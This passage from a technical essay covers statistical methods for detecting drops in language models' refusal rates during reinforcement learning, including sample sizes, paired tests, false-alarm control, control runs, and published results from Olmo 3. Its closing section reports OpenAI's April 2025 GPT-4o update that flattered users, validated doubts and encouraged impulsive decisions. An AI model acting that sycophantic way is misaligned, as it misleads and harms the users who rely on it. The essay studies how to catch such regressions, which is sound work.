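n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the starting rate and p₂ the later one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, z_β is 0.84. A fall from 99% to 97% then requires

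7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004 ≈ 764 prompts

at each checkpoint. An audit of 20 categories would need about 15,000.

The prompts must be independent. Sampling eight responses to each of 96 prompts gives 768 responses, but those to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation were 0.5, the 768 responses would carry about as much information about the category as one response to each of 171 independent prompts. Reworded copies of one request cause the same problem. Repeated responses still help show whether the model has changed on those particular prompts.

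Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. Verma recommends McNemar's test for such paired comparisons, which uses only the prompts whose result changed. If b prompts went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 12 prompts getting worse and 3 getting better, it is 5.4. When very few results have changed, an exact version of the test is more reliable.

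How many prompts pairing saves depends on whether the same prompts keep failing. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 99% to 97%, and every prompt that failed at the start still fails. Only 2% of results change, all for the worse, and about 390 prompts are enough to detect the drop. If the two models' failures are unrelated, about 3% of results get worse and 1% get better, so the test needs about 770 prompts and pairing saves nothing. Real audits will usually fall between these cases, because some prompts are consistently harder but sampling also adds chance failures.

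### False alarms and confirmation

An audit with many categories will often find a "regression" where none exists. If developers test 20 unchanged categories at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Over ten checkpoints, they would run 200 tests and could expect about ten false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each one has to meet a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at a checkpoint to 5% or less. The stricter threshold nearly doubles the number of prompts:

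| Fall to detect | Prompts, testing one category | Prompts per category, testing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 2,310 | 4,410 |
| 99% to 97% | 764 | 1,460 |
| 99% to 95% | 281 | 536 |
| 99% to 90% | 97 | 184 |

Developers can save some of this work by testing in two stages. They test every category at the ordinary 5% level, then retest any that fail, using fresh rollouts from both models. An unchanged category has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm among 20 categories is again about 5%.

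A real fall also has to be detected twice, which has only a 64% chance of happening when each test has 80% power. About 1,025 prompts per category would raise the power of each test to 90% and the chance of confirming a fall to 81%. This is still fewer prompts than the 1,460 needed with the Bonferroni correction.

The retest has to score the starting model again, because its first score may have been unusually high by chance and partly caused the alarm. Reusing that score would carry the same error into the second comparison. Retesting with new prompts from the same category is better still, because it shows whether the loss extends beyond the requests in the audit set.

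Regressions in rare categories remain difficult to detect. An audit with only 50 prompts has 80% power to detect a fall from 99% to about 84%, and would miss most smaller falls. Developers can write more prompts or combine related categories, but a combined score can hide a loss in one category, just as the training reward does.

### Tracing a regression to the filter

A confirmed regression may be unrelated to the filter. Training on mathematics can weaken refusals even when safety prompts stay in the pool, and a poor reward can directly reinforce the wrong behavior.

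The clearest way to find the cause is to repeat the training without the filter, using the same starting model, prompts and number of updates. Suppose the refusal rate on fraud falls from 99% to 94% in the filtered run. If it falls to 98% in this control run, the filter accounts for about four of the five points, but if it falls to 95%, the filter accounts for only about one.

Removing the filter also leaves fewer mixed groups in each batch, which could slow both learning and forgetting. A control that filters after rollouts avoids this difference but still samples every category, so it isolates the effect of skipping prompts before the model answers them.

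One run of each kind may not be enough, because training varies from one random seed to the next. Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each group:

(z_α + z_β)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. In Verma's experiments, σ was about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take 16 runs per group, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 99. Refusal rates near 99% probably vary less. If σ were 1 point, four runs per group would be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

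Few developers can afford even four extra runs of a large model. A cheaper test is to train two copies of a checkpoint saved before the regression for another 100 steps or so, the first with the filter unchanged and the second with the fraud prompts exempt from it. In the first, random prompts from other categories should replace as many of the filter's choices as the fraud prompts replace in the second. If only the second copy keeps refusing fraud, skipping the fraud prompts probably contributed to the regression.

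Starting from a checkpoint saved after the regression gives weaker evidence. If restoring the fraud prompts brings the refusals back, that shows practice can repair the loss, but not that dropping them caused it. The delayed reviews in Qin and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation.

Each comparison should also change only one thing. After one coding run collapsed, Verma added a new clipping rule and a small KL penalty at the same time. The next run was more stable, but Verma acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

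A single run can include a control if developers exempt a random half of the categories from the filter. With 20 categories, they would compare the average change in the ten exempt ones with the average change in the other ten. This estimates the filter's general effect, but it can't show whether the filter caused a loss in any one category. It may also understate the effect, since training a model to refuse one kind of request can help it keep refusing another.

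### Category tracking in published reports

Some developers publish results in enough detail to reveal losses that an average would hide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for its language models after each stage of training and plots training reward separately for mathematics, code and instruction following. The reinforcement learning data covered those three subjects and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

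During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's average across all 20 scores rose from 50.0 to 53.3. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME problems, from 23.5 to 44.3. But the safety score fell from 89.9 to 87.6, and the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.7 to 14.1. The PopQA drop is far larger than chance would explain, since the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was about 0.16 points. Ettinger and colleagues do not list a standard deviation for safety, so the 2.3-point fall is harder to judge.

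The other models' safety scores rose:

| Model | Safety before reinforcement learning | Safety after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B Instruct | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 7B Think | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 32B Think, 750 steps | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| 32B Think, 2,300 steps | 65.3 | 83.6 |

These results don't support blaming the fall on difficulty filtering. Before training the 7B Think model, the developers removed prompts it already solved more than 62.5% of the time, and its safety score rose. They skipped that step for the Instruct models. A single safety score can't show which requests the model handled worse. Latif and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the Instruct model safer on SORRY-Bench, so the overall fall may come from other kinds of request or from differences between the tests.

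To choose the final Instruct checkpoints, Ettinger and colleagues ranked candidates by average score, considered response length, and then tried the models by hand (a "vibe test") to find regressions that their benchmarks might not cover. Ranking by average can favor a checkpoint that has gotten worse in one category, so the manual test is an important safeguard if developers act on what it finds.

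OpenAI did not act on such a warning in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

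OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By April 27 it could see that the behavior was unacceptable, and it began to withdraw the update the next day. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

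The account does not mention a predictive filter, so the case is evidence about the risk of leaving a category unmeasured, not about the effect of skipping prompts. An audit set can likewise reveal losses only in the behaviors its designers thought to include. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its deployment tests. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioral concerns, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the measured results look good.
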